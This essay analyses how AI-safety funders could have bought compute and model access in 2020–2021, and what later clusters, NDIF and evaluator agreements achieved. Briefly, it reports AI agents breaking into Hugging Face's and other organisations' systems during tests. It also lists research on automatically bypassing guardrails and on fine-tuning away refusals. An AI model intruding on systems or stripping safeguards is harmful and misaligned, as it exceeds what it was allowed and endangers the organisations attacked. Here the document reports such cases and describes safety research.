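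The call also pointed applicants to two public models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and said Open Philanthropy would be happy to pay for OpenAI's fine-tuning service as part of a grant. It did not offer access to GPT-3's weights or a way around OpenAI's approval process, which still applied when the call came out.

An earlier draft shows that Open Philanthropy expected some projects to need a lot of computing. The draft application form encouraged applicants to budget for more computing than academic grant applications typically included. It also capped university overheads at 10% of a project's direct costs, which would have left more money for research. The draft set the maximum grant at $750,000, which Open Philanthropy raised by a third before publication.

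These grants were large enough to fund the kind of work that only companies had published. A $1 million grant could have paid for repeating OpenAI's summarising experiment, including the paid human judgements, but not for training a new model the size of GPT-3.

The money came too late to help anyone before 2022. Applications were due on 10 January 2022, and Open Philanthropy extended the deadline by a week. It made the awards in April, about 22 months after the GPT-3 API opened.

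Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gave the total as $14,459,002. The version from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gives it as $16,604,737 after an update in May 2025. Each version lists 24 recipients, though some names differ. If the first list was complete, the average award was about $600,000.

Most recipients worked at universities. They included David Bau, who had worked with Kevin Meng on finding where GPT-2 stores facts, and Colin Raffel, who led the T5 paper. The later list also includes Krueger. Neither version of the list shows how much of the money was spent on GPUs, API bills or human feedback, so we can't tell how far the recipients used the offer to pay for fine-tuning.

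### Was money the main obstacle?

Open Philanthropy could have spent more on computing in 2021. It had expected to recommend over $200 million across its main areas that year, but recommended over $400 million. Most of that was for other causes, including $300 million it announced for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for effective ways to help poor people. But a few million dollars for GPUs or API use would have added little to the total.

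The Long-Term Future Fund had less money to spend, which was a real reason to prefer small grants. It said it had a funding gap and had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million. A single $1 million project would have been a large share of its annual spending.

It is harder to judge whether funders lacked proposals. Krueger asked for computing and received it, but funders did not publish how many such requests they turned down. Researchers had little reason to prepare a proposal for Open Philanthropy while one of its staff was writing that it did not want any. The 2021 fellowship attracted 397 PhD student applicants, though they did not necessarily want to study large models or work on alignment.

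Open Philanthropy also had few people to assess this work. Daniel Dewey had handled Steinhardt's grant and the 2021 fellowships as its programme officer for AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI alignment projects 2022* shows that he was receiving a grant himself by May 2021. Nick Beckstead handled the Redwood grants and wrote much of the call for proposals with Asya Bergal, who also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund. Much therefore depended on a few people, though this does not prove that any of them was too busy to fund computing.

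Researchers were also in short supply. Cotra thought a good software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months and start contributing to her kind of project, but only if an organisation existed to take them on. Funders could pay to create such organisations, as Open Philanthropy did with Redwood, but still needed someone capable of running them.

The clearest reason given for Open Philanthropy's delay is a lack of conviction. Some people worried that impressive demonstrations would encourage companies to invest more in building larger models. Cotra argued in her March post that this harm was probably small. The world was spending about 100 times as much on AI as on the kind of alignment work she proposed, so each extra dollar for that work would have to attract about $100 of AI investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as the alignment work. Still, the worry made her somewhat less enthusiastic,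 partly because she deferred to people who took it more seriously.

Cotra did not say whether this worry caused Open Philanthropy's hesitation. But by October, Open Philanthropy was inviting the applications it had previously discouraged. There is no sign that it had been short of money in March, so it had evidently become more confident that the work was worth funding. A grant-maker at one of the smaller funds, however, could have been fully convinced of the work's value and still unable to pay for much computing.

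## What access could philanthropic money have bought in 2020 and 2021?

Suppose that in 2020 a safety funder had set aside $10 million to spend on model access by the end of 2021. That was about a quarter of what effective altruists spent on AI safety in 2019, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, but Open Philanthropy could have afforded it. The table gives rough estimates for the main things the funder could have tried to buy.

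| Purchase | Likely price | Earliest useful date | Whose consent | Skills needed | Research it would have opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API use | Under $1 million | June 2020 | OpenAI | Writing prompts, basic programming | Tests of ability, truthfulness and bias |
| Shared cluster for open models | About $4 million | Late 2020 for T5-11B, June 2021 for GPT-J | No AI company | Fine-tuning on several GPUs | Training from human feedback, interpretability of mid-sized models |
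| New model of GPT-3's size | About $8 million in 2021, far more in 2020 | End of 2021 | A supplier of GPUs | Training at a scale no outsider had tried | Any experiment on a model of that size |
| Deeper access to GPT-3 | No market price | Perhaps early 2021 | OpenAI, possibly Microsoft | Interpretability, reinforcement learning | Study of GPT-3's activations and checkpoints |
| Places inside a lab | About $300,000 per person per year | Late 2020 | The lab | Enough to satisfy the lab | Whatever the lab allowed |
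| New safety lab | Most of the $10 million | 2021 | No AI company, if it used open models | A leader who could hire and direct engineers | Long projects with a full-time team |

### API use

At Davinci's price of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, $10 million buys

$10,000,000 ÷ $0.06 × 1,000 ≈ 167 billion tokens.

The money would have bought more than half as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's models were generating roughly 6 billion tokens a day in March 2021, so it would have paid for about four weeks of their output for all users combined.

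Outside researchers were unlikely to use this much. Cameron's figures suggest that the academic access programme reached 150 people. If they had shared the tokens equally from October 2020, when OpenAI began charging, to the end of 2021, each would have had about 2.4 million a day. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain’t cheap* quotes Gwern Branwen's estimate that 2 million tokens are roughly 3,000 pages, which makes each researcher's share about 3,600 pages a day. Software can send that many prompts, but researchers would have had to think of experiments that needed them.

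Even $1 million would probably have been plenty. It would have paid for 47 experiments as large as the one Perez and colleagues left out because of its cost.

OpenAI's approval process and quotas therefore limited researchers more than the price did. A very large order might even have made OpenAI suspect someone was trying to copy the model.

A funder might have achieved more by vouching for researchers. OpenAI already relied on some senior academics to do this, and a similar arrangement for a funder's grantees would have cost almost nothing.

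Admitting more people could also have led to discoveries that more tokens would not have. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI's researchers had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, and that outside users then got much better code by designing better prompts.

### A shared cluster for fine-tuning

A funder could have set up a cluster to fine-tune public models without any AI company's permission. At the later price of just under $200,000 for a machine with eight 80 GB A100s, ten machines would have cost about $2 million. Three engineers to run them for two years, at $200,000 a year each, would have added $1.2 million. Networking, storage and electricity might have added another $500,000, for a total of about $3.7 million.

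Renting 80 A100s around the clock at $2.50 an hour each would have cost about $1.75 million a year, or $3.5 million over two years. The funder could have stopped renting if few researchers wanted to use them.

At 16 bytes per parameter, fine-tuning T5-11B takes 176 GB of memory, which fits on three of these cards, and fine-tuning GPT-J takes two. Twenty groups could have worked at once with four cards each. In four days, the whole cluster could have done 320 GPU-days of work, as much as OpenAI used to fine-tune its 6.7-billion-parameter summarising model with reinforcement learning.

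Before the 80 GB card came out, the funder would have needed more cards because each had less memory. Each copy of T5-11B, for example, would have required at least 11 V100s. GPUs were also in short supply, so a funder who ordered machines in the spring of 2021 might have waited as long for them as CoreWeave did. Renting from a large cloud company would have been safer.

Outsiders could have learned the necessary skills fairly quickly. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* says that much of the work is software engineering, common-sense problem-solving and dealing with contractors. Cotra thought several people could do this work under one lead researcher with the judgement to choose good experiments.

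The cluster would have left more than $6 million for people, and human judgements can cost several times as much as the computing. A shared service could have recruited and trained the judges. Cotra hoped for platforms that would let researchers collect good human feedback "at the push of a button", and a funder could have paid a team to build one in 2021.

The main drawback of T5-11B and GPT-J was that they contained less knowledge than GPT-3. Cotra warned that models might not yet be good enough for her more ambitious projects, such as those in which one model helps people judge another's work. But she thought simpler human-feedback projects would still be fairly valuable while researchers waited for better models.

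### A new model of GPT-3's size

The estimated cost of copying GPT-3 fell sharply within two years. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% confidence interval: $5 million to $33 million). Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments raises the estimate to $49 million. For Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, the corresponding estimates are $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total.

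Rethink Priorities attributes part of the fall to the A100, which could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s used for GPT-3. Engineers also had better public software and more published advice by then.

A $10 million budget would therefore probably have been too small in 2020, but it might have been enough by the second half of 2021. If the computing had cost as much as Meta's and salaries had come to $1.7 million, Rethink Priorities' estimate for an average project of this kind, the total would have been $7.7 million. Training text would have added little. Rethink Priorities estimates the cost of producing GPT-3's unprocessed training data at about $660,000, and EleutherAI released the Pile for free.

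A larger budget can partly make up for inexperience. Rethink Priorities estimates that with about $2 million for computing, only the top three to seven AI labs had the talent and hardware to copy GPT-3. With about $10 million, a team would need only about four people with two years of full-time experience between them, gained on models with at least a billion parameters. These estimates are for 2022, and the larger budget has a range of $3 million to $30 million.

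A larger budget helps because it pays for mistakes. A team with $2 million would have to use its GPUs very efficiently and succeed on the first attempt. At EleutherAI's efficiency, a team with $10 million could afford the equivalent of four runs.

The funder would have needed a supplier that could spare hundreds of closely connected GPUs for months, but would not have needed OpenAI's permission. Google's free programme could not meet this need. A member of EleutherAI said on Twitter that the group had asked the programme's head several times, without success, for enough uninterrupted TPU time to train a model with 100 billion parameters.

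The funder could then have published the weights or kept them private. Keeping them private would have avoided the main risks of open release, and approved researchers could still have studied the model's activations remotely. Someone would have had to run the service, but the hardware would have been affordable. Running one copy on eight A100s at $2.50 an hour each costs about $175,000 a year.

People disagreed about how hard it was to run such a model. Cameron said academics could not because spreading a model across several GPUs took "a very rare set of skills". Rethink Priorities thinks that one excellent computer science graduate could learn to run BLOOM in about three months. Part of the difference may be that Rethink Priorities was writing later, when the software was better. Cameron also worked for the company that sold the alternative.

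According to Rethink Priorities, running BLOOM for a day produces 150 million words and costs $240, while the same output from OpenAI's API costs $4,000. The API figure seems to use the price after the 2022 cut. At the earlier price of 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, the same text would have cost about $12,000. But the $7.7 million needed to build a model would have bought 128 billion tokens from the API at that price, so building one would have made sense only for researchers who needed access to the model's internals.

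Those researchers would have had little time to use it, because they could not have started until training finished, probably around the end of 2021.

### How many outsiders could have trained it?

In mid-2020, probably no team outside a company could have trained a model with 175 billion parameters, even with the money. Leahy had copied GPT-2 as an undergraduate, but told Shevlane he could not have copied GPT-3 on his own. GPT-2 generally fits on one GPU, while engineers have to split GPT-3 across many machines. He thought "five to 10 good engineers" could solve the problems with public software such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

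The companies used more people than that. Rethink Priorities puts the core team at 25 for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B. The work was also specialised. DeepMind's paper on its large language model Gopher credits four people with dividing the model across chips, seven with pipelining (passing data through the parts of the model in stages) and eight with hardware efficiency, with some people in more than one group.

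The exact number of qualified outsiders is unknown, but judging by the reproductions of GPT-2 and by EleutherAI's models, perhaps a few dozen people outside the companies had trained a GPT-style model with more than a billion parameters by the end of 2021. None was known to have trained one with 175 billion.

A funder could have increased their experience by paying them to do this work full time. Four people working on billion-parameter models for six months gain two years of experience between them, which is Rethink Priorities' threshold. Ten engineers at $200,000 a year would have cost $3 million for 18 months. That would have left $7 million for computing, slightly more than Rethink Priorities' estimate for OPT-175B.

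EleutherAI was the obvious group to fund. By December 2020, its members were ready to give up on training a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave then offered them computing power, largely because it had no machine-learning engineers and wanted people to test its hardware. A large grant that month could have paid for an established cloud service, so EleutherAI would not have had to wait for CoreWeave's hardware to arrive. Even with the grant, EleutherAI might not have produced a working model by the end of 2021, because its members had never attempted anything nearly so large.

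Universities were unlikely to pay for such a project. A head of engineering at a North American university told Cameron that universities spread their costs over many papers, so they could hardly justify spending millions of dollars on a single paper. A philanthropist could have paid for a model for many groups to study, but would first have needed people who could build it.

### Deeper access to GPT-3

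Paying OpenAI to open up its existing model would have avoided the cost of training a new one, but there was no obvious price. OpenAI didn't say what Microsoft's licence had cost when it announced the deal, which it described as part of a multiyear partnership. A $10 million payment would have been 1% of Microsoft's investment in the company.

There is no public record of OpenAI selling or giving GPT-3's weights to anyone but Microsoft. Shevlane wrote in early 2022 that nobody outside the two companies had the model. OpenAI had been willing to send GPT-2 to some academics, but GPT-3 was worth much more commercially.

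The funder could have asked for access to GPT-3's activations instead of its weights. The GPT-3 paper reports that the largest model has 96 layers, each of which produces 12,288 activations per token. At two bytes per activation, a 1,000-token text produces about 25 megabytes per layer, or about 2.4 gigabytes for all 96. OpenAI could easily have let researchers download one layer's activations at a time. For experiments that used every layer, running the researchers' code on OpenAI's computers would have been more practical.

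Providing this would not have cost much. Three engineers for 18 months, at $200,000 a year each, would have cost $900,000. Five copies of GPT-3 reserved for researchers, each on eight A100s, would have cost about $1.3 million over the same period. Most of a $10 million payment would therefore have been compensation for the risk and distraction.

OpenAI also had a reason to agree besides the payment, since better access might have made researchers less interested in building an open copy of GPT-3. Cameron called OpenAI's lead in computing "tiny" and thought it would last "a year, at best".

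A funder who could pay for an open copy would therefore have had some bargaining power. But a funder with friends at OpenAI might not have wanted to use it, and OpenAI could reasonably have expected EleutherAI to continue its work regardless of what the funder promised.

By early 2022, AI21 Labs and the Canadian company Cohere had each trained a model like GPT-3 and were charging for access through an API. Their rules closely resembled OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use often linked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter by mistake. An offer of $10 million would probably have appealed more to these smaller companies than to OpenAI. A deal with one of them might have given researchers access to the internals of a large model, although too late for most of the period.

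### Places inside labs, or a new lab

A funder could instead have paid for safety researchers to work at a company for a year or two. If each researcher cost $300,000 a year ($200,000 in salary and $100,000 in overheads), $10 million would have supported 16 people for two years. They could have used the company's best models and learned from its engineers.

The companies would have had to agree to accept grant-funded visitors, and they could already pay their own staff. They had less reason to agree if they lacked desks, managers or trust. Cotra guessed in March 2021 that they had few suitable positions. An external grant would have helped most if a company liked a researcher but did not consider the project a priority.

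A company could also decide which experiments a researcher working inside its lab could run and what they could publish. The work could still be useful, as Paul Christiano's project on summaries at OpenAI was.

A new lab would have been more independent. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to Redwood were almost exactly the hypothetical $10 million budget, but only 8% of what Anthropic raised that May. A lab that size could therefore have fine-tuned and studied other people's models, but would have struggled to keep up with the companies that trained the largest ones.

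Such a lab depends heavily on its first few employees. Cotra argued that adding people to a field can become more valuable as the field grows, at least up to a point, because a tiny field has no mentors and no experienced people to hire. She thought experimental alignment research was near that early stage in 2021. If so, the first new lab might have produced little initially but made the next one much easier to start.

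### Was money idle, or were people scarce?

The argument that money sat idle while researchers lacked access starts with how rich some funders were. In August 2021, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked which projects could eventually grow to spend $100 million a year. Eight months earlier, CoreWeave, rather than a safety funder, had rescued EleutherAI's main project.

Academics' accounts also support this view. One university researcher, whom Shevlane calls Kahl, said that in 2016 academics and companies were building basically the same systems at different scales. By 2021, he said, companies could do research that was qualitatively different from what academics could do. More talent at the universities would not have closed this gap without more computing power or access to the companies' models.

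In a retrospective study, Rethink Priorities found that access to computing power was the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by expertise. It estimated that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. It was 85% confident that no academics, independent groups or very small companies had built such a model on their own within two years of the GPT-3 paper. The known models came from companies with more than $10 million in capital, sometimes working with universities or governments.

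But this evidence concerns building large models, and safety researchers could often make do with existing ones. The ratio of 16 to 1 also understates how hard it was to find people, because it includes salaries but not the cost of recruiting good enough engineers. Only a few people had the necessary experience, and a funder could not simply buy it.

Cotra, by contrast, saw the shortage of organisations offering suitable jobs as a bigger problem than the quality of the available models. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the computing power, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but had not done so because they had not fully realised how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size. DeepMind, which had paid more attention to this, had a better model within seven months.

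Researchers' priorities also mattered, and more GPUs alone would not have changed them. The reviewer who later found so little sandwiching suggested that few people liked the idea of handicapping a model on purpose to understand it better.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a shortage of organisations is partly a shortage of money. A grant can pay an engineer to retrain or a researcher to leave a job, though it may take a year or more to have much effect. Money could do much less about a shortage of people able to lead such projects. On balance, the evidence suggests that a lack of computing power was the main obstacle for anyone who wanted to build a large model, while a lack of people and ideas was the main obstacle for most safety research. Researchers who wanted to study GPT-3's internals needed OpenAI's consent.

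### How soon did the funder expect transformative AI?

The best way to spend the $10 million also depends on how soon the funder expected transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In September 2020, she published a draft forecast that estimated how much computation it might take to train such a system, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her median date was about 2050, and she gave roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

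In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Human-level AI is not exactly the same as transformative AI, but a funder who trusted Legg's date in 2020 would have planned for about 8 years instead of 30.

A private or open copy of GPT-3 ready in December 2021 would have cost a funder $7.7 million. Anyone could download BLOOM seven months later, so the funder would have paid $1.1 million for each month of earlier access. Seven months is about 2% of the time until 2050 but 7% of the time until 2028, so the purchase looks better with the shorter forecast, though still expensive.

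Waiting also saved money. After OpenAI's price cut, $10 million bought 500 billion Davinci tokens instead of 167 billion. In March 2022, DeepMind published research on how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it is trained on, and Rethink Priorities estimates that this cut the computation needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. A funder who expected to have 30 years could have spent the first few training people and then bought much more computing for the same price.

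A student who started a five-year PhD in 2021 would finish about 24 years before Cotra's median date, but only two years before Legg's. PhD fellowships and university groups were therefore a sensible investment under Cotra's forecast. A funder who expected transformative AI by 2028 had more reason to retrain software engineers, who could contribute within 6 to 12 months, and to pay for rented GPUs and API use immediately.

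The shorter forecast also made places inside OpenAI and DeepMind more valuable, because the companies leading in 2020 would probably still be among the leaders in 2028, while other organisations might have replaced them by 2050. Cotra also expected people to eventually develop most of the practical knowledge, such as how to collect reliable human judgements, but thought that speeding this up would matter more if there was little time.

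However, a funder who expects transformative AI soon also has more to lose by speeding it up. Rethink Priorities found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities did more than anything else to speed up the development of similar models. An impressive open copy of GPT-3 might have added to that publicity, and losing a few months would matter more to someone who expected to have only eight years. Fine-tuning T5-11B or GPT-J for safety experiments was less likely to speed up AI development.

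A funder could have planned for both dates by reserving a few million dollars for a rented cluster, API bills and human feedback, and spending the rest on people whose work would take longer to produce results. Even Cotra's forecast gave a 15% chance of transformative AI within 16 years, which was a good reason to spend some of the money quickly.

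## What did money buy when funders later paid for compute and access?

From 2022, safety funders paid for several things they could have tried to buy in 2020. The results are some evidence about the earlier choice, although by then computing was cheaper and the available models were better. The table lists the main programmes. Open Philanthropy made four of these grants, and the US government pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric.

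| Programme | Cost | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (after November 2019) | $1,126,160 | Computing and a part-time administrator |
| Hofvarpnir Studios (March 2022) | $1,443,540 over three years | A cluster for two Berkeley groups |
| Center for AI Safety cluster (by March 2023) | Unpublished, perhaps $5.6 million a year | 256 A100s, free for approved projects |
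| EleutherAI's interpretability research | $2,642,273 over four years | A lead researcher and the people she hired |
| National Deep Inference Fabric (May 2024) | $9 million over four years | Remote access to the internals of open models |
| Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley (May 2025) | $2,587,634 over three years | More computing |

### Clusters at Berkeley

Three months into 2022, Open Philanthropy paid Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a cluster for Steinhardt's lab. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI would use it too, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios*. The grant comes to about $481,000 a year, enough to rent 22 A100s around the clock at $2.50 an hour each. Neither Hofvarpnir nor the funder seems to have published a description of the hardware or a list of papers that relied on it, so it is hard to say what research the money produced.

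Open Philanthropy evidently thought the lab still needed computing. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* shows a second grant in May 2025, this time to the university itself. The grant raised the annual amount by 79%, which Open Philanthropy would hardly have done if it had considered the first cluster a waste. But the models people wanted to study had also grown, so part of the increase may only have let the lab keep up.

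The centre also got its own cluster. Some time after November 2019, Open Philanthropy gave the money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that works with the centre. If it made the grant before 2022, this was an exception to the general lack of compute grants in those years. At the later price of just under $200,000 for a machine with eight A100s, the grant would have covered five machines and left more than $100,000 for a part-time administrator. That was apparently enough staff, so a cluster of this size did not require the rare engineers who could train a model like GPT-3.

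A funder could almost certainly have made these grants in 2020, because Open Philanthropy already supported both Berkeley groups and the grants didn't need any AI company's agreement. But the same money would have bought less compute. At Li's 2020 price of $1.50 an hour for a V100, $481,000 a year would have rented 37 of them, which together do about half as much work as 22 A100s. The researchers would also have had only GPT-2, T5 and similar models to run.

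### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gives researchers free access to a much larger cluster. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists 32 machines in Oracle's cloud, each with eight 80 GB A100s. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* cites an archived web page from March 2023 that already offered all 256 GPUs.

Renting that many A100s for a year comes to 2.24 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2.50 an hour, though a customer this large may have got a discount. At 30% utilisation, the whole cluster could have trained a model of GPT-3's size in about five months. But many groups share it, and they work mostly with models that other people trained. The cluster holds shared copies of Llama, Mistral and Pythia, and a group that uses many GPUs waits longer for its next turn.

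The Center for AI Safety credits the cluster with about 50 research projects. They include:

- a way to bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems automatically
- a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie
- a study in which models trained on sentences like "A is B" failed to learn that B is A
- a demonstration that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning makes Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions

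David Krueger, whose Cambridge lab was short of GPUs in 2021, is an author of one of the listed projects. The list is by far the best evidence that shared computing leads to published safety research, but it doesn't show how many of the projects would have happened anyway. Some projects, such as detecting malware on Android phones, are also only distantly related to the problems that worried Cotra.

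The centre tries to avoid speeding up AI in general. Its *New Project Approval Form* excludes work that improves general capabilities, even if safety improves as a result. Open Philanthropy could have attached a similar condition to a cluster in 2021.

Researchers still needed permission to use compute that funders paid for. New outside applicants must now hold an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and the centre's staff must approve each new project. A researcher without the right grant is therefore shut out here too, though by a safety organisation rather than the company that owns the model.

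In 2020 a funder could probably have set up a similar cluster by renting 256 V100s for about $3.4 million a year, but these would have done less than a third as much work as 256 A100s. A bigger difference is that much of the research would have been impossible, because researchers had no GPT-4 to attack and no Llama 2 to retrain, and the models they did have were not trained to refuse requests. The cluster shows that funders could have run such a service, but they would probably have got less from it than the cluster's list of papers suggests.

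### EleutherAI after its large models

EleutherAI eventually received safety money to study models, not to replicate GPT-3. Open Philanthropy paid for Nora Belrose to research interpretability and hire others to help. The grant averages about $660,000 a year, which is roughly the cost of three or four people with generous overheads, based on Rethink Priorities' figures. That is far too little to train a large model repeatedly.

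EleutherAI reports more than 200 papers and 100 million downloads of its models. These totals cover its whole history and include the work of volunteers and other supporters, so they don't show what this grant added. One of its most useful products for safety researchers is Pythia, a family of models it released in 2023 with checkpoints and the order of each model's training data.

A funder in 2020 could not have paid EleutherAI as an organization, because it did not incorporate until early 2023. The funder could have paid members individually, as the Long-Term Future Fund often did with researchers, or asked a non-profit to hold the money.

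An earlier grant would have had a different purpose, though. EleutherAI says it moved beyond training and releasing models as public access to large ones improved. Before GPT-J, its members would have had to build a large GPT-style model in order to study one. The later grant is therefore weak evidence about whether they would have succeeded in copying GPT-3 with philanthropic money.

### Remote access to a model's internals

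The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers examine very large open models without running them on their own computers. The National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the project, which the computer scientist David Bau leads (Northeastern University, 2024). By August 2025, the government had committed $6.2 million of the award, according to HigherGov, a database of public contracts and grants. The project's total cost is higher than the award because NDIF also uses DeltaAI, a supercomputer with separate government funding.

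Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how an experiment works:

1. The researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change.
2. Software on the researcher's computer turns the program into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. NDIF carries out these operations while running a copy of the model that is already in memory. Other researchers share the same copy.
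4. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, a researcher raises the activity of three neurons in a small Llama model, and the model answers "lie" where it would have answered "truth". Users can also compute gradients, change weights and run training loops. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* offers models from GPT-J to Llama-3.1-405B. At two bytes per parameter, Llama-3.1-405B takes up 810 GB, more than a machine with eight 80 GB cards can hold.

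NDIF is good evidence that outsiders could have studied GPT-3's activations without receiving its weights, much as Shevlane had proposed. OpenAI would have had to write the software and add safeguards that NDIF doesn't need, since NDIF hosts public models and doesn't have to stop anyone from copying them. But GPT-3 was less than half the size of the largest Llama model, so its size would not have ruled this out. In 2020 researchers lacked OpenAI's agreement, and a grant to a university could not have secured it.

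Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also provide some evidence that access was not the only thing holding interpretability back. They looked at 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, even though much better open models had become available.

They suspect that researchers used small models partly because large ones were difficult to run, which is the problem NDIF exists to solve. Researchers may also have preferred small models because they were easier to understand. Both explanations imply that publishing GPT-3's weights would not, by itself, have moved most interpretability researchers to GPT-3.

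Philanthropists funded researchers rather than hardware. Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern $1,095,017 over two years for Bau's own research on language models, after an earlier grant in November 2022. Governments can pay for shared hardware of this kind, but the NSF award came four years after the GPT-3 paper, and a philanthropist could have acted sooner.

### Models that companies gave away

Companies released most of the models on these clusters without payment from a safety funder. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many tests, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By comparison, researchers waited 24 months after the GPT-3 paper for OPT-175B.

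The two figures are roughly comparable, since both measure the age of the closed model that the best open model can match. The older figure is less reliable because it depends on a single pair of models, and OPT-175B did not fully match GPT-3. The recent figure is an average, and the gap varies widely between abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber attacks and defence, and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture. Still, outsiders now wait much less time than they did for an equivalent of GPT-3.

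A philanthropist would have struggled to buy this improvement. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 18 times as much as GPT-3. Under the same assumptions that put the cost of reproducing GPT-3 on A100s at $2.3 million, this training run would cost about $43 million, although newer chips would lower that. To keep up, the philanthropist would have had to pay for a new model every few months.

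The releases also don't show that a funder could have persuaded a company to publish a large model in 2020. Few companies had one then, and OpenAI wanted to sell access to its own. By 2025 OpenAI had many competitors that published weights, and in August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, two days before it launched GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 9 points higher on Epoch's index, so OpenAI was still keeping its best model's weights private.

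### Access by agreement

Some outsiders have gained access to private models by agreement with the companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Britain's equivalent had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch that June.

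In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with about as much access as its employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Anthropic had then disclosed that its own models had got into other organisations' systems.

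Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team members have desks and computers at Anthropic, but the company can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Each organisation gets what its assessment requires. This can include checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator with all three has more access than OpenAI's API gave any outside researcher in 2021. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's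 promise of employee-level access.

The evaluators did not pay for this access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, and companies give it free use of their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. But non-profits in Anthropic's planned pilots would use their own funding, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Donors can therefore pay the evaluators' salaries, but the company decides whom to admit.

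It also has a say in what they publish. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports.

METR separately studied Anthropic's internal data on such terms. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates, which made its conclusions harder for others to check.

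OpenAI had GPT-3's checkpoints and training data in 2020 and could have let outsiders work with them, but it had much less reason to do so than in 2026. ITPro attributes the 2026 agreements partly to political pressure, though Mowshowitz says nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. GPT-3 had also caused no incident like the attack on Hugging Face. At $300,000 per person, a team of six would have cost a donor $1.8 million a year. METR, which had years of experience with such evaluations by 2026, did not exist in 2020.
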